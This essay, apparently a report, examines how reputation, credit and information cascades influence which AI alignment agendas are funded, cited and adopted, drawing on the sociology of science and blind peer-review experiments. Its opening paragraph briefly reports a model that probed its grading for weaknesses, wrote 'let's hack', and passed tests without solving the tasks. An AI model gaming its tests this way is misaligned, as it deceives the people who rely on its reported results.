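# How reputation affects which AI alignment research is funded, cited and adopted

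## Alignment agendas, the institutions that adopt them, and the difficulty of isolating reputation

AI alignment is research on making artificial intelligence systems do what people intend. The problem arises because engineers train modern AI systems on examples and scores instead of programming their behaviour line by line, and a system can earn high scores in ways that nobody wanted. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) describes a model that searched for weaknesses in how its programming work was graded, wrote "let's hack", and passed the tests without solving the underlying problems.

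Definitions of alignment vary, but a common one is that an AI's goals, values and behaviour match the intentions of its makers or operators. Those intentions may belong to a developer, a user, a community or society at large, according to the glossary by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Scientists do not know whether today's systems have coherent goals, so most current research deals only with behaviour, as Casper and Mindermann note.

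Researchers also disagree about method, and their work divides into alignment agendas, which are continuing lines of research, each with its own theory of how to get AI systems to do what people intend. A fairly small number of funders, companies, governments and research venues decide which agendas grow. They may respond to the work itself or to reputation, which is what others believe about the quality of a person, group or label before they examine the work.

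### The main agendas

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model towards answers that people rate highly. People compare or score the model's answers, and developers usually fit a second model to predict those ratings. They then train the first model towards answers with high predicted ratings. The method is useful because judging an answer is often easier than writing a good one, as Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out in *What Is AI Safety?* (2025).

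That advantage disappears when people can no longer judge the answers. Scalable oversight research looks for ways to supervise AI systems in these cases. In debate, its best-known proposal, two AI systems (often copies of one model) argue before a human judge. Researchers hope that true claims are easier to defend than false ones. Researchers can test these methods on tasks where the model knows more than the supervisor but less than an available expert, who then checks the result.

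Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal computations produce its behaviour. Researchers break a model into interacting parts, describe what each part computes, and intervene on the parts to test that description. The term also refers to the community that does this work.

Singular learning theory is a branch of mathematical statistics that studies models, such as neural networks, in which many different internal settings can produce the same behaviour. Alignment researchers, most visibly at the organisation Timaeus, use it to look for abrupt changes in a network's structure during training, hoping to notice a dangerous trait while it is forming.

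Agent foundations is mathematical and philosophical research on what a rational, goal-directed agent is and how to make one safe. It mainly concerns future systems far more capable than people, and much of it involves no experiments on existing models.

A capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something dangerous, such as help a novice build a biological weapon. The evaluation doesn't change the model, but its results can change what a company does next. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models could help novices build such weapons.

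These agendas differ greatly in size. Gavin, the compiler of a 2023 index of active safety research, guessed that about 1,000 people worked full time on RLHF and related training methods, 80 on the more ambitious forms of mechanistic interpretability, a little over 60 on capability evaluations, and 10 on the Timaeus programme. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* gives a looser estimate of more than 500 staff for the training methods. These figures are rough, but even an error of a factor of two or three would leave the largest agendas far bigger than the smallest.

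### Who decides, and what uptake means

An organisation takes up an agenda by funding it, citing it, hiring for it, using it in products or writing it into policy. The evidence of uptake depends on the organisation.

Philanthropic funders adopt an alignment agenda by giving it a grant. Government science agencies have shown limited interest in alignment research, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, so non-profit groups depend on donors worried about advanced AI. Many of these donors have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct charity where it does the most good. The best-known funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI in roughly two years from January 2024. Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder.

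AI companies adopt an agenda by assigning staff and computing power to it, or by using its methods to train and test their products. Their publications are an incomplete record of this. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff closely reviewed drafts before release, and that their comments were mostly about appearances. Researchers who expected the company to block publication could avoid the project. A company may therefore publish few papers on a topic because it lacks interest or because it is reluctant to publish.

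Governments can require a practice by law, fund research on it, or set up a public institute to carry it out. Capability evaluation has an advantage over the other agendas in gaining this government backing. Casper and Mindermann write that existing regulations and company commitments call for risk assessment, and that the results can determine whether a system costing billions of dollars goes into use. Most such practices remain voluntary. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but only a few jurisdictions that had begun to make parts of them legal requirements.

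Academic venues help research spread through acceptance, citation and the training of students, but much alignment research bypasses them. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the evaluation group Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is a long time in this field. Many researchers instead post on preprint servers, on the web forum LessWrong, or on its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum. Admission to the Alignment Forum depends on reputation, because new members must earn "significant trust" from existing ones, and a job in alignment research is not enough.

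The same people move among these institutions, so the institutions' decisions are not independent. The founder of METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, and several of its researchers came from leading AI companies, and it has hired former staff of Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving also paid for the 2025 *Shallow review*, one of the overviews that newcomers use to choose an agenda. If a funder backs a line of work, a company hires from it and a forum promotes it, an outsider may count three endorsements when only one of the three judged the work and the other two deferred to that judgement. A series of decisions in which people follow earlier choices and ignore their own evidence is called an information cascade.

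### Four channels of reputation

A prominent person's name on a proposal can make people more likely to open it or read it patiently. The name of an employer or university can do the same for unknown authors. An employer's name is also evidence of what access the researchers had, since only the developers of the leading closed models can give their researchers full access to them. This gives readers a reason beyond prestige to take a company's interpretability paper more seriously.

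The third channel is the label under which research is presented. Gavin complained in 2023 that "alignment" was attracting opportunists because the word was confusing and "attracts money and goodwill", and that researchers had already half abandoned "AI safety" after others stretched its meaning. Gavin's own index had to be relabelled as a list of "technical AGI safety" (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that matches people at most mental work), because a strict list of alignment research would have left out evaluations and much of interpretability. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue more broadly that a field's boundaries influence who reads and collaborates with whom, and who gets invited to advise on policy. On their account, people in AI safety often treat research on algorithmic bias or privacy as marginal, even though it aims to prevent harm from AI.

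Researchers receive credit for a result through authorship, citation, prizes, jobs or grants, and they compete for it partly by claiming to have been first. Some researchers in natural language processing, an older field, say that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability "reinvent" or "rediscover" existing methods. If so, a funder who accepts the newcomers' account will overestimate the new community's productivity and may pass over the people who did the work earlier.

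The channels through which reputation acts are hard to tell apart in practice, because a single paper may have a famous author with a famous employer, a fashionable label and a claim to be first.

### Rival explanations

An agenda may also grow for reasons that have little to do with reputation, such as working well or being commercially useful. RLHF, for example, is useful to a company selling a chatbot that has to follow instructions. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney and Guest (2024) examined the research output and incentives of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. They found few or no papers in some areas where they expected commercial incentives to stay weak, including the risks of interactions between AI systems and the design of systems with formal guarantees. An agenda in one of these areas could be neglected without having a poor reputation.

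Tools, students and timing matter as well. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics regarded alignment as "very fringe". Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with mentors, have risen about twentyfold in three years. An agenda that had suitable projects for beginners during this rise was likely to grow, regardless of who backed it.

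Nearly all of these accounts could help explain the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability, and they don't exclude one another. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, has attributed it to the sentiments of Anthropic's leadership and associated grantmakers. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, who study language models, pointed in 2024 to a market in which students need advisers and funders need recipients. A year earlier, Gavin had remarked that the field was easy to enter and had plenty of ready-made projects. The interest may also reflect the methods' usefulness, since some developers now use them to supplement alignment evaluations, although Casper and Mindermann consider it unclear how much the methods add to simpler techniques.

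Reputation is generally hard to isolate because it is confounded with quality. The two tend to occur together, so an effect of one can look like an effect of the other. Good work makes people famous, so a link between fame and funding could be due entirely to the quality of the work. Fame then attracts money, equipment and strong students, which improve the next piece of work. Azoulay, Stuart and Wang (2012), in *Matthew*, separate this effect of fame on quality from the narrow Matthew effect, the tendency of already recognised researchers to receive more credit for comparable work.

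To separate the effect of reputation from that of quality, the study followed citations to articles that scientists had published before winning a prestigious appointment, so the money and staff it brought could not have improved the articles. It paired each article with a very similar one by a scientist who had been a close contender for the appointment. With controls only for the quality of the scientist, the appointment seemed to have a relatively large effect on citations. The effect fell significantly when the study also controlled for the quality of the article. A comparison of famous and obscure alignment researchers that ignores differences between their papers is likely to exaggerate the effect of reputation in the same way.

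Controls of this kind are hardest to build when quality is uncertain, which is also when they matter most. As Simcoe and Waguespack (2009) observe in *What's in a (Missing) Name?*, status should count for more in those settings, but the person studying the decisions cannot measure quality well either. Alignment is an extreme case because much of the work concerns systems that do not yet exist, and specialists disagree about what would count as success.

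### Reputation as evidence

An evaluator who looks at authors' names may be acting sensibly. Simcoe and Waguespack studied the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet. It received about 80 new or revised manuscripts a week, averaging 23 pages each, which was more than anyone could read closely. If well-known authors write better proposals on average, starting with theirs is a reasonable use of limited time. Alex Altair, an independent alignment researcher who recently vetted applicants for a new team, told the publication Transformer that he preferred people already known to him for much the same reason, because a stranger has to be checked from the beginning.

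A shortage of expertise is a separate reason to rely on reputation. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asked how a novice can choose between experts who disagree, and listed five sources of evidence: the arguments the rivals present, the agreement of other experts, appraisals of the rivals' expertise (including credentials), signs of interest or bias, and track records. Several of these are close to reputation as defined here. A grant officer without a mathematics degree would struggle to assess a proposal in singular learning theory without them.

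Track records and agreement among experts often take expertise to evaluate. Checking a track record requires knowing which of a person's earlier claims turned out to be true. In alignment, the record may be thin, and it may also be irrelevant because success with today's models does not establish that a method will work on much stronger ones. Agreement among experts is also weaker evidence when they share an employer, a funder or a circle of friends.

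Simcoe and Waguespack adapted a test from the economics of discrimination to check whether favouring known names does harm. If reviewers hold famous authors to a lower standard, the work they accept from those authors should be worse on average than the work they accept from unknown ones. High-status authors received more citations from inside the standards body, but their names may have caused this. Citations from patents and academic articles outside it showed no difference, and Simcoe and Waguespack tentatively concluded that names had served as useful signals of quality. The test compares only averages, however, so it could miss a group with many excellent proposals getting its worst ones accepted too easily.

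### The same work under another name

Any finding about reputation has to address whether the same work would have fared differently under another name. The sociologist Robert Merton retold an old example in 1968. The physicist Lord Rayleigh submitted a manuscript from which his name had somehow gone missing, and a committee rejected it as the work of a crank. When the committee learned who had written it, they found merit in it after all.

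A name conveys information about skill, reliability and access to resources as well as status, so readers may respond differently to the same work under another name without acting unfairly. For this reason, Simcoe and Waguespack treat the effect of hiding a name as an upper limit on the effect of status.

Researchers can test the effect of reputation on how a manuscript is received by changing the name on it and keeping the text the same. They cannot do this with an agenda, because a famous backer brings money and recruits, and after five years the work itself is different. They also cannot rerun the history of RLHF with unknown inventors. The closest substitutes are cases in which reputation would lead to one outcome and other factors to another, such as an agenda that stalled despite famous support, or a method from little-known researchers that spread because companies needed it.

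## Theory: how credit and status should steer the choice of research

Sociologists, philosophers and economists have developed several theories of how recognition guides research. They developed them for other sciences, but the theories apply to any field in which people choose between uncertain approaches. They disagree about how a famous supporter affects a research agenda, and about whether an approach that many researchers already pursue should attract newcomers or deter them.

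### Priority and the Matthew effect

In *Priorities in Scientific Discovery* (1957), Robert Merton argued that scientists often fight over who was first because recognition is the only property they keep in a discovery. Science values originality above almost everything else, yet scientists have to give their discoveries away by publishing them. They claim priority to defend the recognition. Newton and Leibniz fought over the calculus, and Merton found many similar disputes. Vanity was a poor explanation for them, since some involved people who were otherwise modest, and others involved friends and bystanders who had nothing to gain.

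Famous scientists can get more than their share of the credit for research. In *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968), Merton named this the Matthew effect, after the verse in the Gospel of Matthew that says those who have will be given more. Drawing on Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with American Nobel laureates, he described it as occurring mainly when a famous scientist wrote a paper with an obscure colleague, or when the two made the same discovery independently. A laureate in chemistry remarked that readers remembered the laureate's name on a paper and forgot the others.

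The laureates saw the effect as an injustice to individuals. Merton pointed out that it could still help science as a whole, because nobody can read everything. Studies at the time found that the average chemist read about 0.5% of the articles in chemistry journals, and that psychologists chose 15 to 23% of what they read based on who wrote it. Readers also expect a famous author's paper to be important, so they read it more carefully and get more out of it. A good idea may therefore spread faster when a well-known person presents it.

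Readers who rely on reputation may miss good work by unknown people. The Royal Society, for instance, rejected John Waterston's classic paper on the speed of molecules as "nothing but nonsense". Merton admitted that almost nothing was known about how often editors and referees made this kind of mistake. The evidence for the effect as a whole was mostly testimony from laureates, which is somewhat more credible because they were describing a bias in their own favour.

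Merton also described a slower process, cumulative advantage, in which recognition brings resources that make further recognition more likely. Six American universities had produced 22% of doctorates in the physical and biological sciences, but 69% of the doctoral graduates who later won Nobel prizes. Better laboratories and teachers could explain this, but so could selection, since these universities also attracted the most promising students.

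*The Role of the Matthew Effect in Science* (Strevens 2006) defends an explanation of the Matthew effect under which it allocates credit fairly, although scientists believe it is unfair. It could be fair, for example, if a trusted name makes other researchers more willing to rely on a result, because the famous author would then have contributed something extra. An unknown author with an equally sound paper would still have good reason to complain.

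### Dividing researchers between agendas

Merton's theory concerns who gets credit for existing work. Philosophers later asked how the hope of credit affects what people choose to work on.

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) imagined chemists who want to find the structure of an important molecule. They can use X-ray photographs or build models by guesswork, and everyone agrees that the photographs are more promising. It is therefore sensible for each chemist to choose the photographs, but if they all do, the community has nobody trying the other method in case the photographs fail.

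Now suppose that the chemists care only about winning a prize. If a method succeeds, everybody using it has an equal chance of getting the prize. Each chemist's chance therefore falls as more people join a method, and at some point a chemist does better by switching to the less promising one. Kitcher showed that chemists who want the prize can divide their labour better than chemists who want only to be right.

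A worked example gives a sense of the sizes involved. Take 100 researchers and two alignment agendas, A and B. With n people working on A, its chance of success is

A(n) = 0.8(1 − e^(−n/20)),

and with m people working on B, its chance is

B(m) = 0.4(1 − e^(−m/20)).

However many people join, A's chance cannot exceed 80% and B's cannot exceed 40%. The first 20 people take an agenda about 63% of the way to its ceiling, and the next 20 add only another 23%. Kitcher assumed, to keep the algebra short, that the two methods could not both succeed. Here they can, and their chances are independent, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

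1 − (1 − A(n))(1 − B(m)).

The best split maximizes this figure. Credit-seekers instead move between agendas until the expected credit per person is the same in both, which happens when A(n)/n = B(m)/m. If a famous backer doubles the credit for success in A, the condition becomes 2A(n)/n = B(m)/m. The results below are rounded to whole people.

| How researchers choose | People in A / B | Chance that A succeeds | Chance that B succeeds | Chance that at least one succeeds |
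|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone picks the more promising agenda | 100 / 0 | 79.5% | 0% | 79.5% |
| Best possible split | 68 / 32 | 77.3% | 31.9% | 84.6% |
| Credit-seeking, equal credit | 72 / 28 | 77.8% | 30.1% | 84.5% |
| Credit-seeking, credit for A doubled | 93 / 7 | 79.2% | 11.8% | 81.7% |
| Credit-seeking, credit for B doubled | 50 / 50 | 73.4% | 36.7% | 83.2% |

With equal credit, researchers acting in their own interest divide themselves between A and B in almost exactly the best split. If A then gains a famous backer, three quarters of the people in B leave for A. This is a severe loss for B, but it lowers the chance that at least one agenda succeeds by less than three percentage points.

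The loss is small because both curves flatten. Agenda A already has most of the people it can use, so the 21 newcomers raise its chance of success by only 1.4 points. B's chance of success falls by far more, but B makes a difference only when A fails, which happens about a fifth of the time. The chance that A fails and B succeeds drops from 6.7% to 2.5%, and subtracting A's gain leaves a net loss of about 2.8 points.

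A backer for B does less damage, because the 22 people who leave A were adding little there. A small bonus for B would even help, since the group would settle at the best split if success in B earned about 14% more credit than success in A. So reputation can move many people without doing much harm, and evidence that it has moved them is not enough to show that the outcome is worse.

The outcome is much worse for methods that make slow progress until they have a critical mass of workers, which Kitcher also considered. As an extreme case, suppose that two independent agendas each have a 50% chance of success with at least 40 people and no chance with fewer. An even split of 100 researchers gives a 75% chance that at least one succeeds. If a famous backer doubles the credit for one agenda, people leave the other until it drops below 40, after which the rest have no reason to stay. Everyone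 ends up in the same agenda, and the chance of success falls to 50%.

The damage also persists if the backer loses interest, because a single researcher who returns to the abandoned agenda still has no chance of success, so nobody returns. Kitcher's remedy was to have people move in groups, as when the head of a laboratory changes direction and takes the students along. A funder could do the same by paying for 40 positions at once.

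Much therefore depends on whether an alignment agenda needs a critical mass of researchers. Work that requires a shared body of theory or expensive equipment may need one, while mathematics that one person can do alone may not. Nobody has measured these curves for alignment.

### The priority rule and what researchers know

In Kitcher's lottery, the prize goes to someone who used the successful method. The rule in real science is harsher. The first to make a discovery gets the credit, and a close runner-up may get almost none. *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (Strevens, 2003) defended this rule as a way of allocating researchers. A second discovery of the same thing usually adds little benefit to society, so it makes sense for the reward to drop sharply after the first.

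Strevens compared the priority rule with a scheme called Marge, which rewards researchers according to how much they add to their project's chance of success. In his model, more researchers join the project with the higher maximum chance of success under the priority rule than under Marge, and this comes closer to the best allocation.

The argument assumes that researchers know a great deal. Muldoon and Weisberg (2011), in *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor*, tested what happens when they know less. They simulated 500 researchers choosing between an easier and a harder project under Marge. When all the researchers could see what everyone else was doing, most chose the harder project, as in the earlier results. Muldoon and Weisberg then placed the researchers at random points on a grid 35 units wide and limited how far each could see. At a range of 12 units or less,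 a majority chose the easier project, and below 7 units nobody chose the harder one, because the researchers could not see how crowded the easier project had become.

The rough staff estimates in Gavin's index and the *Shallow review* help with this problem by showing newcomers to alignment research which agendas are crowded. Such lists would push people towards neglected agendas if Kitcher and Strevens are right about what researchers want.

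Muldoon and Weisberg raised a deeper objection, to the success curves themselves. A research programme rests on either sound or faulty assumptions, and no number of chemists could have made phlogiston, a substance that does not exist, explain combustion. A 40% chance of success is therefore an estimate, and researchers' estimates differ. In simulations where researchers disagreed about how hard the projects were, between 1 and 12% of a population of 500 chose the wrong project, and the error was always too many on the easier one. With 50 researchers, about 17% wrongly chose the harder one. Several alignment agendas have closer to 50 people than 500, so the theory does not predict whether disagreement would put too many of them on easier or harder projects.

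Racing to be first can also make research less reliable. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein modelled scientists who decide how long to work on a project, knowing that rivals may publish before them. The most promising projects attract the most competitors, so the model predicts that scientists rush these projects most and do them worst. *Novelty versus Replicability* (2017) argues that the priority rule also discourages people from repeating earlier experiments, because a replication is never first. If many published findings are wrong, even a community that divides its labour well may be counting false findings as successes.

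The priority rule is less severe in practice than in theory. Stein (2021) used a public archive of protein structures to identify teams that had raced to the same result. The losers were only 2.5% less likely to publish. They were 18% less likely to appear in a top-ten journal and received 20% fewer citations, but finishing second was still worthwhile. If alignment works in a similar way, a priority claim should shift credit between groups but leave the loser with some, and people should be less afraid of a crowded agenda than a winner-take-all model implies.

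### Information cascades among funders

In Kitcher's model, researchers know each agenda's prospects and avoid crowded agendas. A funder who does not know the prospects may treat a crowd as evidence that the agenda is good. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) shows how this inference can lead rational people to ignore what they know.

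Suppose several funders decide in turn whether to support a new agenda, which is equally likely to be good or bad. Each makes a private assessment that is right 60% of the time. They can see whether earlier funders gave money, but not how those funders assessed the agenda.

The first funder has only its own private assessment, so it follows that. The second funder can infer that assessment from the first funder's decision. If its own assessment agrees, it makes the same decision. If the two assessments conflict, the evidence is evenly balanced and the second funder tosses a coin.

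Now suppose that the first two funders have both given money, and a third privately thinks the agenda is bad. The first grant shows one favourable assessment, which cancels the third funder's unfavourable one. The second grant is weaker evidence, since it may have come from a coin toss, but it raises the third funder's estimate of the chance that the agenda is good to about 53%, so the third funder gives money too.

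The third funder would have given money whatever its private assessment had been, so later funders learn nothing from its grant. The fourth funder therefore faces the same evidence as the third and makes the same choice, as does every funder after it, in what is called a cascade. If the first two funders had declined, the same reasoning would have led every later funder to decline. If one had given and the other declined, their decisions would have cancelled out, and the third funder would have been in the same position as the first.

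The first funder funds a good agenda with probability 0.6. If it does, the second also funds it with probability 0.8, which is the 0.6 chance of a favourable assessment plus half of the 0.4 chance of an unfavourable one, because a coin toss decides when the second funder's assessment conflicts with the first funder's decision. Both therefore fund the agenda with probability 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. Both decline with probability 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28, and they split with probability 0.24. A split only restarts the process, so the chance that a good agenda ends in a cascade of rejections is 0.28/(0.48 + 0.28), or about 37%. The chance that a bad agenda ends in a cascade of funding is the same.

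A lone funder would be wrong 40% of the time, and a long line of funders deciding one after another would do hardly better. If 101 funders had instead pooled their assessments and taken a majority vote, they would have been right about 98% of the time. The chance that a cascade has started, with funders copying earlier decisions regardless of their own assessments, is 76% after two decisions and 94% after four.

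Reputation enters this model when the other funders believe that one has better judgement. Suppose the first funder is right 61% of the time, the others are right 60% of the time, and everyone knows this. The second funder now has slightly more reason to trust the first funder's decision than its own assessment, so it copies the decision even when the two conflict. Later funders do the same, so every decision depends on the first assessment and is wrong 39% of the time. The slightly better-informed leader has made the group's decisions slightly worse, because the others stopped contributing what they knew. The group would gain only if the leader's accuracy exceeded about 63%. The economists Pastine and Pastine found a related result in simulations, where more accurate private information did not always make wrong cascades rarer.

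A cascade is also fragile, because even after a hundred grants the case for the agenda still rests on the decisions of the two funders who started the run. If one unfavourable public report appears, as reliable as a single private assessment, the next funder with a negative view will decline. The agenda could then lose its support quickly, even though little new evidence has appeared. *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a later review by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), lists this fragility among the theory's main findings, along with poor use of information and inaccurate decisions.

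The model leaves out that funders talk to each other, that some publish their reasons, and that a large grant signals more confidence than a small one. All of this reveals private information, which makes a rational cascade harder to sustain. But people may not be so rational. *Naïve Herding in Rich-Information Settings* (2010) considers followers who treat every earlier decision as independent, overlooking that earlier followers were copying too. They give the earliest opinions too much weight and can become fully confident in a wrong answer, even when there is enough information that rational people never would.

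Some funders may also follow others to protect their standing. Neill, in *Cascade Effects*, distinguishes informational cascades from reputational ones. A grant officer who privately doubts an agenda may still fund it because failing alongside other funders is less embarrassing than failing alone. The two kinds of cascade look alike from outside, but in a reputational cascade, better evidence about the agenda might change the officer's opinion without changing the funding decision.

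Limiting contact between researchers can reduce these errors, but it slows progress. *New Approaches to the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Weisberg, 2010) describes the philosopher Kevin Zollman's simulations of scientists who learned from their own experiments and from their contacts. Scientists arranged in a ring, each with two contacts, reached the truth more often than scientists who all shared their results. In groups of ten, however, the fully connected scientists were about five times faster when they succeeded. Alignment funders who expect powerful AI soon may reasonably prefer speed, but that leaves them more exposed to a shared early mistake.

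### Movements, bandwagons and umbrella terms

In the models above, agendas already exist and people only choose between them. Sociologists have paid more attention to how an agenda starts, acquires tools and gets a name.

Scott Frickel and Neil Gross (2005), in *A General Theory of Scientific/Intellectual Movements*, studied collective efforts to pursue a research programme against resistance from other scholars. They proposed that such a movement is more likely to emerge when high-status people are unhappy with the dominant ideas in their field. Having done well under the existing arrangements, these people have secure jobs, money and contacts, and colleagues take their complaints seriously, whereas a graduate student with the same complaint risks their career and may not get a hearing.

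Frickel and Gross argue that, besides high-status founders, a successful movement needs jobs and funds, places such as laboratories and conferences where supporters can recruit, and a way of presenting its ideas that appeals to people in the wider field. A famous founder whose students cannot find work will have trouble sustaining a movement. Frickel and Gross drew these general propositions from existing studies of particular movements, so they are better read as a list of things to check than as measured effects.

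Joan Fujimura (1988) gave tools a much larger role in *The Molecular Biological Bandwagon in Cancer Research*. Fujimura uses "bandwagon" to mean a situation in which many people, laboratories and organisations commit their resources to one approach. The paper's example is American cancer research, which moved rapidly in the 1980s towards studying oncogenes, genes that can help turn a normal cell into a cancerous one.

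Fujimura traced the growth to a package that combined a theory with standard techniques for manipulating DNA. Different specialists could connect the theory to their own work because it was so general. The techniques had become routine enough for other laboratories to learn, and they turned a vague question about cancer into projects that a student could finish. Funding agencies could present the work as progress against a disease, and young scientists could build careers on it. Once many laboratories had invested in the same equipment and skills, the approach became even easier to adopt.

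People on such a bandwagon are still using their own judgement, unlike people in a cascade. The approach has become more useful to them, at least as a source of papers, but it may not be the best way to cure cancer. Similarly, an alignment method that produces many publishable projects may not be the best way to align AI.

Arie Rip and Jan-Peter Voß (2013) discuss terms such as "nanotechnology" in *Umbrella Terms as Mediators in the Governance of Emerging Science and Technology*. An umbrella term covers different kinds of research and connects them to a public hope or concern. Policymakers can set up a programme under the term without deciding exactly what belongs there. Researchers can then describe their existing work in the same words and apply for its funding. If the term lasts, institutes and journals form around it, and people's jobs come to depend on it.

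A successful label therefore has a reputation of its own, which a little-known researcher can benefit from by using it. It also creates a measurement problem, because the number of people working under a name can rise sharply while the research stays the same. A new name can also change the research, when a funding programme uses it to bring together people who had not worked with one another. "Alignment" and "AI safety" are plausible umbrella terms, and "mechanistic" has come to cover several kinds of interpretability.

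### Predictions for records and cases

Several of these theories may be true of the same research agenda, but they predict different patterns in citation and funding records, and a different order of events in a case history.

| Theory | Expected in the records | Expected in a case history |
|---|---|---|
| Matthew effect | Comparable work gets more credit under a better-known name | An idea from an obscure author gets attention only after someone famous restates it |
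| Division of labour by credit | Newcomers avoid an agenda once it has many workers for the credit on offer | People leave a crowded agenda for a neglected one, perhaps a whole laboratory at a time |
| Information cascade | Later funders follow earlier ones even when their own assessments differ | Early choices have lasting effects, and modest public news reverses them suddenly |
| Intellectual movement | Founders were eminent before the agenda grew | Growth depends on jobs and places to recruit, and stalls without them |
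| Bandwagon | Growth follows the release of tools and spreads to groups with no tie to the founders | Newcomers cite manageable projects as their reason for joining |
| Umbrella term | Use of the label grows faster than the methods or references change | Researchers rename existing work after money becomes available under the label |

Some of these theories differ most clearly in how newcomers affect an agenda's appeal to other researchers. If researchers divide their labour by expected credit, each new arrival makes an agenda less attractive to the next. In a cascade, an early arrival makes the agenda more attractive because it seems to reveal something about the agenda's quality. On a bandwagon, newcomers also attract others, but by improving the tools and training that everybody uses. A funder's private scores could help tell a cascade from a bandwagon. In a cascade, the funder may support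 an agenda despite scoring it poorly, while on a bandwagon the scores should improve as the tools do.

Dates also help distinguish between explanations. If a famous founder promoted an agenda for years but it grew only after usable software appeared, the software probably mattered more than the founder. If the money came before any tools or results, reputation is a more likely explanation, though the funder may simply have judged the idea promising. A record that shows only a famous backer followed by rapid growth is much less useful, because it fits the Matthew effect, a credit bonus, a cascade and an intellectual movement equally well.

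## Experiments and matched comparisons: does a known name change how research is judged?

Experimenters measure the effect of an author's name by showing it to some reviewers of a paper, hiding it from others, and comparing their verdicts. They have done this mostly in peer review at conferences and journals. In single-blind review, reviewers know who wrote the paper, but authors don't know who reviewed it. In double-blind review, neither knows who the other is.

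### Conference review with and without names

Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017), in *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, ran single-blind and double-blind review at the same time at a computer-science conference on web search and data mining. They randomly split the reviewers into two equal groups and let only one group see the authors' names and institutions. Nearly all of the 500 papers received two reviews from each group.

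The double-blind scores served as a measure of each paper's quality. When papers scored equally on this measure, reviewers who could see names favoured well-known authors and institutions. The odds of a favourable recommendation (the chance of getting one divided by the chance of not getting one) were 1.63 times as high for a paper with a famous author, 1.58 times as high for one from a top university, and 2.10 times as high for one from Google, Microsoft, Yahoo or Facebook. A paper that otherwise had a 50% chance would have a chance of about 62%, 61% or 68%, respectively. The estimates are imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals of about 1.05 to 2.5 for famous authors and 1.3 to 3.4 for the companies.

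These figures may overstate the effect of names because the measure of quality was poor. The scores of two double-blind reviewers of the same paper had a correlation of only 0.38. If famous authors write better papers and the double-blind scores miss part of the difference, single-blind reviewers may still notice it in the text, and the analysis would count their higher scores as an effect of the name. Reviewers also chose which papers they wanted to review, so a paper's single-blind and double-blind reviewers may have differed in interests or expertise. On the other hand, the manuscripts carried no names, and single-blind reviewers saw the authors only on the review website, which may have weakened the effect. The experiment ended before the reviewers discussed the papers, so it did not measure any effect on acceptance.

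*Blinded versus Unblinded Review* (Pleskac, Kyung and colleagues, 2025) used a similar design for 530 submissions to a conference on judgment and decision-making. Each submission had at least three single-blind reviewers, who could see the authors' names, and at least three double-blind reviewers, who could not. Single-blind reviewers favoured papers with more senior co-authors. They also favoured first authors who were PhD students or research scientists, which a simple preference for status would not predict. Only 40% of the top-rated submissions were the same under both systems.

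Much of that disagreement was noise. Tomkins and colleagues cite an experiment in which a large machine-learning conference sent some papers to two parallel committees. The results implied that repeating the process would accept only 38 to 64% of the papers accepted the first time. Aczel, Barwich and colleagues (2025), in *The present and future of peer review*, also report weak agreement, with an average correlation of 0.34 between two reviewers' ratings across 45 studies. In *Does Hiding Author Names Make Science Fairer?* (2025), an announcement by the operations-research association INFORMS, Pleskac called variability between reviewers by far the strongest effect in the study. For a single paper, then, which reviewers it gets may matter more than the name on it. Over many papers, the luck of reviewer assignment tends to even out, but an advantage from a name recurs each time.

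The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading venue in machine learning, a field closer to alignment, switched from single-blind to double-blind review in 2018. Sun, Danfa and Teplitskiy (2021), in *Does double-blind peer review reduce bias?*, analysed 5,027 submissions from 2017 to 2020 and ranked them by their authors' citation counts. Review scores for the top third fell after the switch, while those for the other two thirds did not change significantly.

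Acceptances hardly changed, probably because most of the affected papers scored well above the acceptance threshold. About half of all submissions were successful by the study's definition, which included invitations to a workshop. A bonus for fame changes decisions only near the threshold. If the threshold is 5.5, for example, losing 0.3 points without its author's name would get a paper rejected if it had scored 5.6, but not 7.0. The same bonus could matter more to a funder that supports one proposal in ten, if many well-known applicants score just above its threshold.

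The fall in scores is also weaker evidence that names affect reviews than it appears. In Sun and colleagues' linear fit of scores against prestige, scores fell from 2017 to 2018 by about 0.30 points on a ten-point scale for the most cited authors and 0.20 points for the least cited. The difference between the two drops could easily be chance, and reviewers may simply have been stricter with everyone in 2018. The blinding was also incomplete, because authors had posted nearly half of that year's papers online before the decisions.

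Sun and colleagues found that papers rejected in 2018 gathered fewer citations over the next two years than those rejected in 2017. The double-blind reviewers in 2018 may have been better at spotting weak papers, or they may have been harsher on novel work, which often takes longer to attract citations. Sun and colleagues raise the possibility that well-known authors can use their reputation to get a hearing for risky ideas, and lose that ability when their names are hidden. This would be a drawback of blind review for a young field such as alignment.

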